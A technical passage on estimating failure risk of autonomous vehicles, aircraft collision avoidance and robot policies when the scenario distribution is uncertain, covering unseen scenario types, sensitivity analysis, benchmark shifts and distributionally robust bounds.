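The score also becomes less useful as a check once developers train on it. *RLFTSim* (2026) fine-tunes traffic agents by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the realism score. This is a reasonable way to improve the agents, but the score then no longer measures them independently. An evaluator who needs a crash rate should compare features that the developers did not optimise, such as how often near misses occur in the simulated traffic and how hard the drivers brake in them.

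### Scenario types that nobody recorded

The comparisons so far cover only scenario types that appear in the recordings or the generator. Estimating how much is missing from both is an old statistical problem with two forms.

The coupon-collector problem asks how many random draws it takes to see every one of $K$ types. If all types are equally common, the expected number is

$$K\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1K\right)$$

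For 30 scenario types, this is about 120 encounters. But real scenario types are far from equally common. If one of the 30 occurs once in 10,000 encounters, it takes 10,000 encounters on average just to see that type. The formula also requires the evaluator to know $K$.

The unseen-species problem does not require $K$. It takes its name from biologists who catch animals and want to know how many species they have missed. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types seen exactly once, $f_1$:

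$$P(\text{next encounter is of a new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose an evaluator has sorted 1,000 recorded encounters into 30 types, six of which occurred once and three twice. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then about 6 in 1,000, with a standard error of about 3.5 in 1,000. The reasoning is that a record picked at random from the 1,000 has a 6 in 1,000 chance of being the only one of its type. A related formula, $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of types seen once and twice, gives a rough lower limit on the number of types still unseen, here six.

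These unseen types can account for most of the risk. If the car fails in 5 per cent of encounters with them, they contribute 0.006 × 0.05, or 300 failures per million encounters. If the 30 known types contribute another 20 per million, a test using only those types would understate the total failure rate by a factor of 16, even if the generator modelled each of them perfectly.

The estimate gives the total probability of new types but does not indicate what they are or how dangerous they will be. It also depends on how finely the evaluator divides encounters, because splitting "pedestrian crossing" by clothing and weather would produce many more types seen only once. It assumes that encounters are independent and come from the same conditions of use. A week of recordings around one set of roadworks therefore provides less evidence than its length suggests, and recordings from Michigan cannot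 show how many new types a vehicle would encounter in Mumbai.

De Gelder's completeness measure estimates the expected error of the fitted distribution only within a known scenario type. For example, it shows whether more recordings of cut-ins would still change the model of cut-ins. It can therefore indicate that the data are nearly complete even when an entire scenario type is missing.

### One generator for training and testing

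Developers increasingly use the same simulators to train a system and to test it. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* lists training and testing as the purposes of realistic simulators. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies and found that generative models perform well at producing scenarios for both testing and improving driving systems, but often generalise poorly to situations that are rare in their training data.

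If one generator produces both the training and the test scenarios, the test cannot reveal the generator's errors, and training may teach the car to exploit them. For example, a car follows another at 20 metres per second, reacts after half a second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The generator's drivers never brake harder than 5 metres per second squared, so a gap of 4 metres is always enough to avoid a crash. If training rewards progress and penalises crashes, the car might learn to keep a gap of 10 metres.

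Real drivers sometimes brake to a standstill at 8 metres per second squared, and the car then needs a gap of about 18 metres. With its learned gap, it crashes whenever the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop at more than 6 metres per second squared. If this happens in one braking event in 1,000, the real failure probability is 0.1% per event, but the generated tests show no failures however many the evaluator runs. Training in real traffic would have favoured a longer gap, so here the generator's error created the hazard as well as hiding it.

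The other agents can cause the same problem. SMART's agents can coordinate to avoid crashes when SMART also drives the car, and a planner trained among such agents could come to rely on their cooperation. This risk is greatest when training uses only self-play, in which copies of one driver share the road. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, drivers trained this way scored only 0.68 on realism, with particularly low likelihoods for speed, acceleration and the distance they kept from others. Testing them against their own copies would not show how people react to their driving.

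A second generator helps only if its faults differ from those of the first. Two generators trained on the same recordings may both fail to produce hard braking, and much of the research on traffic agents uses one dataset, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly warn, in discussing representativeness, that test scenarios and reference data often come from the same limited source and can share its biases. The evaluator should fit the second generator to recordings from other places and vehicles, preferably with a different type of model, and run the trained car in both generators. A much higher failure rate in the second would suggest that the car had adapted to the first generator.

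In the braking example, the evaluator could also find the fault without running the car, by comparing the generator's decelerations with those in independent recordings. If one real braking event in 1,000 is harder than 6 metres per second squared, 3,000 recorded events have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that hard. A single such event, unless it is a sensor error, proves that the generator's upper limit is too low.

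## Recomputing the risk under other plausible distributions

When two fitted generators match the recordings about equally well, or a comparison shows that a generator is slightly wrong, the evaluator needs to know how much the choice of generator or the error could change the risk estimate. The simplest way to find out is to choose some alternative distributions and recompute the failure probability under each. A useful alternative is supported by evidence, such as recordings from a second city, winter weather records, or another family of curves that fits the data. Making everything 10 per cent worse gives the evaluator no way to judge whether the result is plausible.

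Changing one factor at a time is easy to interpret but can miss the largest effects. Suppose a car crashes only when another vehicle cuts in with a short gap on a wet road, and crashes in one out of five such cases. One cut-in in 1,000 leaves a short gap, 10 per cent of cut-ins happen on wet roads, and the fitted distribution treats short gaps and wet roads as independent.

| Change to the distribution | Crashes per million cut-ins |
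|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Short gaps twice as common | 40 |
| Wet roads twice as common | 40 |
| Both changes together | 80 |
| Original frequencies, but half of all short gaps occur on wet roads | 100 |

The last change has the largest effect, although it alters only how often short gaps and wet roads occur together and leaves each as common as before. An evaluator who varies one frequency at a time never tests such a change.

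Some assumptions cannot be changed by adjusting a number. If a generator's drivers always notice the car ahead, the evaluator has to replace the generator to find out what inattentive drivers would do. For the German motorway cut-ins described earlier, replacing a normalizing flow with kernels raised the estimated collision probability by a factor of about 40.

### Reusing old runs

The evaluator can often test an alternative $p'(x)$ without any new simulation, by reweighting the stored runs as in the bootstrap. A run drawn from $q(x)$ now gets the weight $w_i = p'(x_i)/q(x_i)$. This works under three conditions:

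- The alternative changes only how often scenarios occur. If the evaluator changes the car's software or the simulated friction, the old outcomes no longer hold.
- The stored runs record everything whose probability changes. An evaluator who did not store the weather cannot reweight for more rain.
- The original distribution could produce every failing scenario that the alternative can, as importance sampling always requires.

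Even when all three conditions hold, a few runs may receive most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The value of $n_{\text{eff}}$ ranges from close to 1, when one run has nearly all the weight, to the number of runs, when all the weights are equal.

The earlier importance-sampling example had 10,000 runs and 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.002, and gave an estimate of 20 in a million. Suppose that five of those runs had a gap below 3 metres, and that two of the five ended in a crash. The fitted distribution gives such gaps a probability of 1 in a million, but recordings from a denser city suggest 100 in a million. Under this alternative, the two crashes have a weight of 0.2 each, and the other 98 keep almost the same weight as before. The estimate rises to 60 in a million, and the effective sample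 size of the crashes is

$$\frac{(98 \times 0.002 + 2 \times 0.2)^2}{98 \times 0.002^2 + 2 \times 0.2^2} = 4.4$$

Two crashes now account for two thirds of the estimate. If only one of the five runs had crashed, the estimate would have been about 40 in a million, and with three crashes about 80. The remedy is to simulate perhaps 1,000 new cut-ins with gaps below 3 metres and keep the old runs for everything else.

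The evaluator should calculate the effective sample size over the failing runs. Over all 10,000 runs it is about 5,000 both before and after the change, because the harmless long-gap cut-ins dominate the sum. A high value also does not prove safety. If none of the old runs had included a gap below 3 metres, all the crashes would have had equal weights and an effective sample size of about 100, but the estimate would have missed most of the risk.

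Reweighting works worst for long scenarios with a disturbance at every step, because small differences between the original and alternative distributions multiply over the steps. Suppose the disturbance is normally distributed sensor noise at each of 100 steps. If the alternative makes the noise 10 per cent wider, 10,000 reweighted runs are about as informative as 1,050 runs sampled from the alternative. If it makes the noise 20 per cent wider, the reweighted runs provide almost no information, and the evaluator has to run the simulation again.

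### The derivative of the failure probability

For small changes to a parameter, the evaluator can calculate a derivative instead of testing alternatives one by one. If $\theta$ is a parameter of the scenario distribution, then

$$\frac{dP_{\text{fail}}}{d\theta} = \int_F \frac{\partial p(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta}\,dx = E\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{x\in F\}\;\frac{\partial \ln p(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

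The right-hand side is an average over scenarios, so the evaluator can estimate it from the stored runs, using their likelihood ratios if the runs came from importance sampling. The evaluator only needs to differentiate the formula for $p$, so the system under test can remain a black box.

Multiplying the derivative by $\theta/P_{\text{fail}}$ gives the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the failure probability for a 1 per cent change in the parameter. Suppose the reciprocal of the time to collision follows an exponential distribution with a mean $\mu$ of 0.1 per second, and the car crashes whenever the time to collision is below 1 second. The crash probability is $e^{-1/\mu}$, or 45 in a million, and its elasticity is $1/\mu$, or 10. Underestimating the mean by 1 per cent therefore makes the crash probability about 10 per cent too low.

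The higher a parameter's elasticity, the more precisely it must be estimated. With 2,500 recorded cut-ins, the standard error of the fitted mean is 2 per cent, which alone gives the crash probability a standard error of about 20 per cent. An evaluator with several parameters should rank them by elasticity times relative uncertainty. A parameter with an elasticity of 10 that is known to within 1 per cent matters less than one with an elasticity of 2 that is known to within 30 per cent.

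The derivative gives accurate predictions only close to the fitted value. If the mean were 20 per cent higher, the straight-line prediction would be three times the original crash probability, but the true figure would be 5.3 times. The derivative also does not show whether the assumed family of distributions is wrong.

### Errors in the operational profile

Software engineers had already studied the same kind of sensitivity. *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* (Musa, 1994) examined how errors in a program's operational profile affect its failure intensity, the rate at which it fails in use. If the program's faults are not fixed, the effect is easy to calculate, because the overall failure probability is an average of the operations' failure probabilities weighted by use, as it was for the two cars. If operation $k$ fails with probability $f_k$, errors $\Delta\pi_k$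 in the operations' shares of use change the overall probability by $\sum_k \Delta\pi_k f_k$, which is zero if every operation is equally reliable. For the two cars, each percentage point of distance that moves from motorways to junctions adds 0.49 failures per million kilometres for car A but only 0.17 for car B.

*A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors* examines reliability-growth models, which predict future failures from those that testers have found and fixed. Chen, Mathur and Rego generated random flow graphs to represent programs, introduced errors into the profile, and compared four models. Errors in the reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile. One likely reason is that a wrong profile also changes which faults testers find. The simple sum above therefore suits a finished system better than one that engineers are still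 repairing.

Weyns and Runeson (2005), in *Sensitivity of system reliability to usage profile changes*, distinguish the maximum sensitivity to one change in the profile from the statistical sensitivity to many independent changes. An evaluator needs the maximum sensitivity to judge a single doubtful assumption, while the statistical sensitivity suits many small estimation errors, which partly cancel.

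In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) showed how to transfer a reliability bound from one operational profile to another. If a fault causes failure with probability $\lambda$ per test, the probability that it causes no failure in $T$ tests and then causes one on the next is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^T$. This is largest when $\lambda = 1/(T+1)$ and is always below $1/(eT)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. If testers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, a program that started with $N$ faults therefore fails on the next test with probability below $N/(eT)$. For ten faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is about 370 in a million.

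For a new profile, Bishop multiplies the bound by

$$S = \sum_j \frac{L(j)}{L}\,\frac{q'(j)}{q(j)}$$

where $L(j)/L$ is the share of the program's code in segment $j$, and $q(j)$ and $q'(j)$ are the numbers of times that the segment runs per test under the old and new profiles. In his example, the program has a common part and two branches, all of equal length. Testers send 99 per cent of runs down one branch, but in use the runs split evenly. The neglected branch now runs 50 times as often as in testing, so the bound rises by a factor of 17, from 370 to about 6,300 in a million. If the testers had split their runs evenly and the users had not, the bound would have stayed the same. Bishop calls such a profile fair, and notes that loops and dependent branches usually rule out a perfectly fair one.

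The method assumes that each fault is in one segment of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs. That assumption does not suit a neural network, which typically performs the same calculations for every image. Every ratio $q'/q$ would be 1, so the bound would not change even if the car moved from dry roads to snow. For a learned system, the evaluator would have to replace code segments with groups of scenarios and assume that each group has its own failure rate. As with neglected branches, a type of scenario that was rare in testing needs extra tests if it could become common in use.

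### Varying many factors at once

An evaluator who doesn't yet know which factors matter can vary all of them together and measure the influence of each. Latin hypercube sampling spreads a limited number of runs evenly over every factor. To choose $N$ scenarios, the evaluator divides each factor's distribution into $N$ slices of equal probability and draws one value from each slice, then shuffles each factor's values separately and combines them into $N$ scenarios. Ten Latin hypercube draws always include exactly one from the top tenth of each factor's distribution, whereas ten ordinary random draws have a 35 per cent chance of including none.

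The PAWN index, a measure that Pianosi and Wagener developed, shows how much a factor influences a numerical outcome $y$, such as the distance at which a car stops. Let $F_y(y)$ be the share of all runs with an outcome of at most $y$, and $F_{y\mid k}(y)$ the same share among runs in which the factor falls in interval $k$ of its range. The index is

$$S = \underset{k}{\text{median}}\;\max_y\,\big|F_y(y) - F_{y\mid k}(y)\big|$$

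An index near 0 means that knowing the factor barely changes the distribution of outcomes. Estimation error makes the index slightly positive even for an irrelevant factor, so the analyst also calculates it for a dummy factor with no effect and ignores any factor whose index is no higher than the dummy's.

Coppola, D'Aniello and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing safety functionalities in the design and validation of driving automation*, used both methods on a simulated emergency braking system. They started from a test by Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that rates new cars, in which a cyclist rides out from behind an obstacle into the car's path. The simulated system brakes at 6 metres per second squared once the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds. The protocol fixes the bicycle's speed at 15 kilometres per hour, but Coppola and colleagues varied it from 10 to 40, along with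 the car's speed, the road's slope, the bicycle's length and width, and the obstacle's two coordinates. They drew 4,000 scenarios, giving each factor an independent uniform distribution.

The car failed to stop in time in 1,213 runs, or 30 per cent. It also failed in 10 of the 54 tests on a grid based on the Euro NCAP values, or about 18 per cent. At worst, it stopped 2.7 metres past the expected point of impact on the grid and 6.8 metres past it in the larger sample. The PAWN index was 0.365 for the bicycle's speed, 0.320 for the car's speed and 0.113 for the slope, while the other four factors scored below the dummy input. The value of 0.365 means that restricting the bicycle's speed to a typical narrow interval changes the share of runs that stop within some distance by 36.5 percentage points.

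The ranking depended on which runs Coppola and colleagues included. When they considered only the failures, the car's speed became more influential than the bicycle's, because failures were especially common above 50 kilometres per hour. The indices were too high with fewer than 2,000 runs and settled at around 3,500 runs.

Coppola and colleagues drew the bicycle's speed uniformly from 10 to 40 kilometres per hour, which puts a third of cyclists above 30, where failures outnumbered successes. The 30 per cent failure rate is therefore not an estimate of risk on the road. They chose this distribution to look for unknown hazards without relying on human driving data. The study shows that the bicycle's speed is worth measuring carefully, and that a test at one fixed speed gives little information about the system's limits.

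Latin hypercube sampling also covers combinations of factors less well than single factors. Dividing each of seven ranges into four parts gives 16,384 combinations, so 4,000 runs leave at least three quarters of them untested. The PAWN index has a related weakness when failures are rare. If a system fails once in a million scenarios, 4,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly contain no failures, so the index would describe only how the system behaves when it works.

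### Measuring volume instead of probability

An evaluator who distrusts all the available probabilities could report the share of the stated ranges, by volume, in which the system fails, without considering how often each scenario occurs. The 30 per cent in the cyclist study is a sampled estimate of such a share.

The result depends on how the evaluator describes a scenario. If a car fails at gaps below 10 metres and gaps range from 5 to 100 metres, the failing share of the range is 5 out of 95 metres, or 5 per cent. Measured by the reciprocal of the gap, the range runs from 0.01 to 0.2 per metre, and the same failures cover 0.1 to 0.2, or 53 per cent. The reciprocal is a plausible choice, since Zhao and colleagues used it in the Michigan cut-in model. The result also depends on the limits of the range. Extending the range to 200 metres halves the first figure to 2.6 per cent but lowers the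 second only to 51 per cent.

Volume is therefore a failure probability under a uniform distribution that depends on the chosen variables and limits, although the word "volume" hides this assumption. Volume is still useful for comparing two versions of a system when the new version fails only in scenarios where the old one also failed. The new version then has no greater volume in any variables, and no greater failure probability under any scenario distribution. If each version fails in scenarios where the other does not, the evaluator needs probabilities to rank them.

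### Aircraft collision avoidance

In safety evaluations of aircraft collision avoidance systems, assumptions about the traffic interact with assumptions about the pilot. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about to come too close. Evaluators test it on an encounter model, which is a probability distribution over the speeds, altitudes, climb rates and turns of two aircraft around their closest approach. Analysts usually fit this model to radar recordings.

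The usual failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The main result is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without the system})}$$

A ratio of 0.1 means that the system removes 90 per cent of the risk, and a ratio above 1 means it makes flying more dangerous. The number of encounters per flight hour cancels out, so an error in that number does not affect the ratio, but an error in the mix of encounters can.

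The following simplified example shows why. Two aircraft fly level on an exact collision course, and one pilot receives an instruction to climb. After a delay of $d$ seconds, the pilot accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, until the aircraft climbs at 25 feet per second. If the instruction comes $t$ seconds before the closest approach, the aircraft gains about

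$$25\,(t-d) - 39 \text{ feet}$$

The pilot needs to respond for at least 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. When the instruction comes 25 seconds ahead, a pilot who delays 19 seconds can still do this. When the other aircraft changes course late and the warning is only 12 seconds, a pilot who delays 5 seconds gains 136 feet, but one who delays 8 seconds gains only 61.

This example uses two encounter sets and two pilot models. In the first set, 5 per cent of the collision courses give the short warning, and in the second, 40 per cent do. In the first pilot model, 95 per cent of pilots respond after 5 seconds and 5 per cent never respond. In the second model, 65 per cent respond after 5 seconds, 30 per cent respond after 8 seconds, and 5 per cent never respond.

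| Pilot model | Risk ratio, 5% short warnings | Risk ratio, 40% short warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 95% respond after 5 seconds | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 65% after 5 seconds, 30% after 8 seconds | 0.065 | 0.17 |

The choice of encounter set doesn't affect the ratio when pilots respond promptly, and slower pilot response changes it only slightly under the first encounter set. An evaluator who changed one assumption at a time would therefore conclude that the ratio is robust, but changing both more than triples the risk.

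The evaluator could estimate the risk under either encounter set by reweighting runs stored from the other, because both contain the same types of encounter. Switching from the first pilot model to the second requires new runs, because the first assigns zero probability to a delay of 8 seconds.

A real risk ratio also includes collisions that the system causes, for example by telling a pilot to climb into the path of an aircraft that was about to level off safely. Suppose 1,000 of a million encounters are collision courses. The system fails to resolve 50 of them and turns 100 of the harmless encounters into near collisions. The ratio is then (50 + 100)/1,000, or 0.15, and two thirds of it comes from encounters that needed no intervention. An encounter set that contains only collision courses would give a ratio of 0.05.

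ACAS X, a newer family of systems, can have the problem described earlier, in which the same generator produces both the training and test scenarios. Its engineers derived its advice by optimising against a probabilistic model of aircraft motion and pilot response, so the evaluator should include an encounter set and a pilot model from other sources.

### Changed layouts and disturbances in robot tests

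*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies named alternatives to robot arms that follow written instructions such as "put the cream cheese on the bowl". It builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many learned policies now succeed almost every time. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* defines 22 static shifts, which are set before the robot starts, and 20 runtime shifts, which occur while it works. A static shift might move the target, swap two objects, turn the camera or add a permanent control delay. A runtime shift might move the target as the gripper approaches, block the camera briefly or repeat an old command. Reviewers checked that each shifted task remained possible.

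The researchers tested 17 policies on eight tasks. Under static shifts, the average success rate fell by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, depending on the policy. Under runtime shifts, it fell by 16.7 to 32.5 points, with a mean of 26.5. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the policies. The layout columns cover changes to the positions and shapes of objects and the space around them, along with a few related changes such as briefly hiding the target.

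| Policy | Original tasks | Layout changed before the start | Layout changed during the task | Sensor faults during the task | Control faults during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 80.4 | 85.3 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 60.7 | 60.5 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 52.2 | 77.3 | 90.5 | 96.8 |

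Changes of layout and permanent faults both did far more damage than temporary faults in sensing or control. The first four policies in the table still succeeded in 80 to 89 per cent of runs with a brief delay in the data, but in fewer than 5 per cent with a fixed change to the control timing. A disturbance model with the right average delay but the wrong duration could therefore give a very misleading failure rate.

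The benchmark gives every type of shift a similar weight, and its designers chose how severe to make each one, so the average drop of 26.5 points doesn't estimate how often a robot would fail in use. An evaluator can weight the separate success rates by how often each condition occurs in the intended workplace. If 10 per cent of jobs involve a changed layout and the rest match the original tasks, π0.5 would succeed in about 90 per cent of jobs. If half involve a changed layout, it would succeed in 77 per cent. The ranking of policies can also change, since FastWAM beats π0.5 by 4.5 points on the original tasks but loses to it by 3.7 points under runtime shifts.

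The researchers also combined shifts. Five policies succeeded in 70 to 88 per cent of runs with a tighter opening alone, and in 87 to 99 per cent with a new object colour alone. With both changes, all five fell to between 9 and 13 per cent. If the two changes had acted independently, OpenVLA-OFT would have succeeded in about 66 per cent of runs instead of 12.5 per cent.

Part of this collapse may come from the tests themselves, which would weaken what looks like strong evidence for testing factors together. Five quite different policies all scored close to one in eight, the score a policy gets if it solves one of the eight tasks every time and never solves the others. When an object blocked the place where the robot had to put its load, the five policies succeeded in 15 to 21 per cent of runs. When the researchers also displaced the robot's joints, success rose to between 60 and 81 per cent.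 A second disturbance should not make a task easier, so the combined tests probably differ from the single ones in some other way, such as where the blocking object stands. The human review covered 1,648 tasks with a single shift each, so before relying on the combined scores, an evaluator should check that a person controlling the robot can still complete the combined tasks.

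## Bounding the risk over a whole set of distributions

Named alternatives cover only the changes that the evaluator thought of. To cover the rest, an evaluator can take every distribution within a stated distance of the assumed one and find the highest failure probability that any of them gives. These distributions form the ambiguity set, and the assumed distribution $p(x)$ at its centre is the nominal distribution. If $r(x)$ is a candidate for the real distribution, $D$ the chosen distance and $\rho$ the radius of the set, the worst-case failure probability is

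$$P_{\text{worst}} = \max_{r:\;D(r\,\|\,p)\,\le\,\rho}\;\int_F r(x)\,dx$$

If the real distribution lies in the set, the real failure probability cannot be higher than this.

Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, places bounding risk over a set of distributions between two older approaches. An engineer who knows only the range of possible disturbances has to prepare for the worst one, which is often too cautious, while assuming a complete distribution gives a less cautious answer that may be wrong. Yang models the middle case as a game in which a controller chooses an action at each step and an imaginary opponent then picks the most harmful disturbance distribution in the ambiguity set.

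The worst-case risk depends mainly on the distance used to define the set of distributions. This section uses the example of a system with a nominal failure probability of one in a million, whose evaluator suspects that the scenario distribution is slightly wrong.

### The Kullback-Leibler bound

Let $P$ be the nominal failure probability and $R$ the failure probability under $r$. To find the largest $R$ in the set, we need only consider distributions that rescale $p$ by one constant inside the failing region $F$ and another outside it. Any $r$ in the set can be replaced with $p(x)$ times $R/P$ inside $F$ and $p(x)$ times $(1-R)/(1-P)$ outside. The new distribution still gives $F$ a probability of $R$, and its Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$ is no larger. This is because the divergence is the average under $p$ of the convex function $t\ln t$, where $t=r(x)/p(x)$, and by Jensen's inequality,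 replacing $t$ with its mean in each region cannot raise that average.

The worst distribution therefore moves probability from the safe scenarios onto the failing ones and changes nothing else. This leaves a problem with two outcomes, failure and no failure, and $P_{\text{worst}}$ is the value of $R$ above $P$ that solves

$$R\,\ln\frac{R}{P} + (1-R)\,\ln\frac{1-R}{1-P} = \rho$$

*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) proves the same reduction for a whole family of divergences.

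When $R$ is small, the equation is close to $R\,(\ln(R/P) - 1) = \rho$. If $P$ is one in a million and the radius $\rho$ is 0.01, the solution is $R = 0.00157$. This can be checked by hand, since $\ln 1570$ is 7.36 and 0.00157 × 6.36 is 0.01. The worst case is therefore about 1.6 failures in 1,000 scenarios, or 1,570 times the nominal risk. In this worst-case distribution, every failing scenario is 1,570 times as common as assumed, and every other scenario is 0.16 per cent rarer.

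The bound depends on the system only through its nominal failure probability $P$. Two cars with the same $P$ get the same worst case, even if one fails in ordinary short cut-ins and the other in a combination of events that could hardly become more common in traffic.

The bound also does not cover scenarios that the generator cannot produce, however large the radius. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler set gives zero probability to whatever has zero probability under the nominal distribution.

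### The chi-square bound

For the chi-square divergence, the bound has a simple formula. The difference between the two failure probabilities is

$$R - P = \int \big(\mathbf{1}\{x\in F\} - P\big)\,\big(r(x)-p(x)\big)\,dx$$

The extra $P$ in the first bracket changes nothing, because $r-p$ integrates to zero. Now multiply the first bracket by $\sqrt{p(x)}$ and divide the second by it. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the integral of a product is at most the square root of the product of the integrals of the two squares, which gives

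$$R - P \;\le\; \sqrt{\int \big(\mathbf{1}\{x\in F\}-P\big)^2 p(x)\,dx}\;\sqrt{\int\frac{\big(r(x)-p(x)\big)^2}{p(x)}\,dx}$$

The first square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $P$, and the second is the square root of the chi-square divergence, so

$$P_{\text{worst}} = P + \sqrt{\rho\,P(1-P)}$$

This bound is exact as long as it does not exceed 1, because a distribution that moves probability only onto the failing scenarios attains it. Aigner-Horev and colleagues derive the same formula but define the chi-square divergence as half the value used here, so their radius of 0.005 corresponds to our 0.01.

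In the example, a radius of 0.01 gives 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or 101 in a million. This is lower than the Kullback-Leibler figure of 1,570 partly because the two divergences have different scales. For small changes spread over all scenarios, the chi-square divergence is about twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A fairer comparison uses a chi-square radius of 0.02, which gives 142 in a million, still about one-eleventh of 1,570. The rest of the gap exists because the Kullback-Leibler divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio $r/p$, so making a few rare scenarios far more common adds little to it. The distribution that gave 1,570 in a million has a chi-square divergence of about 2.5.

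The choice of divergence also determines how heavy a tail the evaluator considers. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021) calculates the tail of the worst-case distribution when the nominal one has a power-law tail. Using the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is a function of the chi-square divergence, halves the exponent of the tail. If the nominal chance of exceeding a level $x$ falls as $1/x^4$, the worst-case chance falls only as $1/x^2$.

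### A mild change at the same distance

Suppose the system fails when a normally distributed quantity, such as a sensor error, is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, which happens once in a million scenarios. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by $\delta$ standard deviations gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\delta^2/2$, so a shift of 0.14 has a divergence of 0.01. The failure threshold is then 4.61 standard deviations above the new mean, and the risk rises to 2 in a million. The shifted distribution is as far from the original as the worst-case distribution is, but it only doubles the risk.

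| Nominal failure probability | Worst case, Kullback-Leibler radius 0.01 | Worst case, chi-square radius 0.01 | Mean shifted by 0.14 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 in 1,000 | 4.2 in 1,000 | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,570 in a million | 101 in a million | 2.0 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 795,000 in a billion | 3,160 in a billion | 2.4 in a billion |

A limit on divergence restricts how much the distribution can change in total, but not which scenarios the change affects. The mean shift spreads its change over all scenarios, most of them harmless, whereas the worst-case distribution concentrates it on the failures. When failures are rare, the Kullback-Leibler bound hardly depends on how safe the system is. Making the car 1,000 times safer, by cutting its failure probability from one in a million to one in a billion, only halves the bound.

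In the normal example, the worst distribution is implausible. Its density jumps by a factor of 1,570 at exactly 4.75 standard deviations, where this particular car begins to fail, and nothing in the sensor would cause such a jump. A similar jump is more plausible for a learned system. If a perception network fails to recognise one unusual kind of vehicle and a delivery company then buys thousands of those vehicles, the failing scenarios could become 1,000 times more common while everything else stays the same.

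Enough data can rule out such a change. If the worst distribution were the real one, the system would fail in about three of 1,900 recorded scenarios. An evaluator who simulates the system in 1,900 independent recordings from the conditions of use and sees no failures can therefore reject that distribution with 95 per cent confidence.

### Moving scenarios instead of reweighting them

Divergences measure changes in how often scenarios occur, while Wasserstein distances measure changes in the scenarios themselves. The infinity-Wasserstein distance, which gives the simplest bound, is the furthest that any scenario has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is the average movement. Generator A in the earlier comparison was only 0.02 metres from reality on average, but its infinity-Wasserstein distance is 25 metres because some of its 30-metre gaps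 should have been 5-metre gaps.

In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive the bound by pairing real scenarios with nominal ones. If the real distribution is within $\rho$ of the nominal one, each real scenario can be paired with a nominal scenario at most $\rho$ away. If the real scenario is a failure, its nominal partner is therefore within $\rho$ of the failing region. So the real failure probability is at most the probability, under the nominal distribution, that a scenario is in the failing region or within $\rho$ of it.

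To find out whether a simulated scenario is in the enlarged region, Cherenson and colleagues use a safety margin $H(x)$, which is negative when the system fails. They assume that the margin is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that moving a scenario by a distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $L\,d$, for some constant $L$. Every scenario in the enlarged region then has a margin of at most $L\rho$, so

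$$P_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; \Pr_{x\sim p}\big[\,H(x)\le L\rho\,\big]$$

The evaluator can estimate the right-hand side from nominal simulations by counting near misses as failures. The simple braking controller crashes at a closing speed of 10 metres per second if the gap is under 11.25 metres. If only the gaps are uncertain, by up to 1 metre, $L$ is 1 and the evaluator counts every gap up to 12.25 metres as a failure.

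In the one-in-a-million example, letting every value move by up to 0.14 standard deviations gives a worst case of 2 in a million, and the worst distribution is the shifted normal. Letting values move by a full standard deviation gives 87 in a million. These bounds are much lower than the divergence bounds because only scenarios that were already close to failure can become failures. Unlike a Kullback-Leibler set, this set also includes scenarios that the generator never produced, if they are close to ones it did.

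Cherenson and colleagues use the bound inside a safety filter, a program that switches a vehicle from its normal controller to a cautious backup before the risk becomes too high. At each decision, the filter simulates hundreds of possible futures for each of several switching times, counts those with a margin below $L\rho$, and picks the latest switching time that keeps the failure probability under a set limit. They first tested it on a simple vehicle model, for which they had built the nominal distribution by moving each real noise sample by exactly $\rho$, so the assumption about the radius held by construction. The chosen switching time met the safety limit in 94 to 100 per cent of trials; the theoretical guarantee was 90 per cent.

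| Simulated vehicle | Trials | Safe without the filter | Safe with the filter | $L$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, noise fitted to recorded laps | 50 | 76% | 92% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| F-16 in a canyon | 50 | 40% | 88% | 50.0 | 1.0 |

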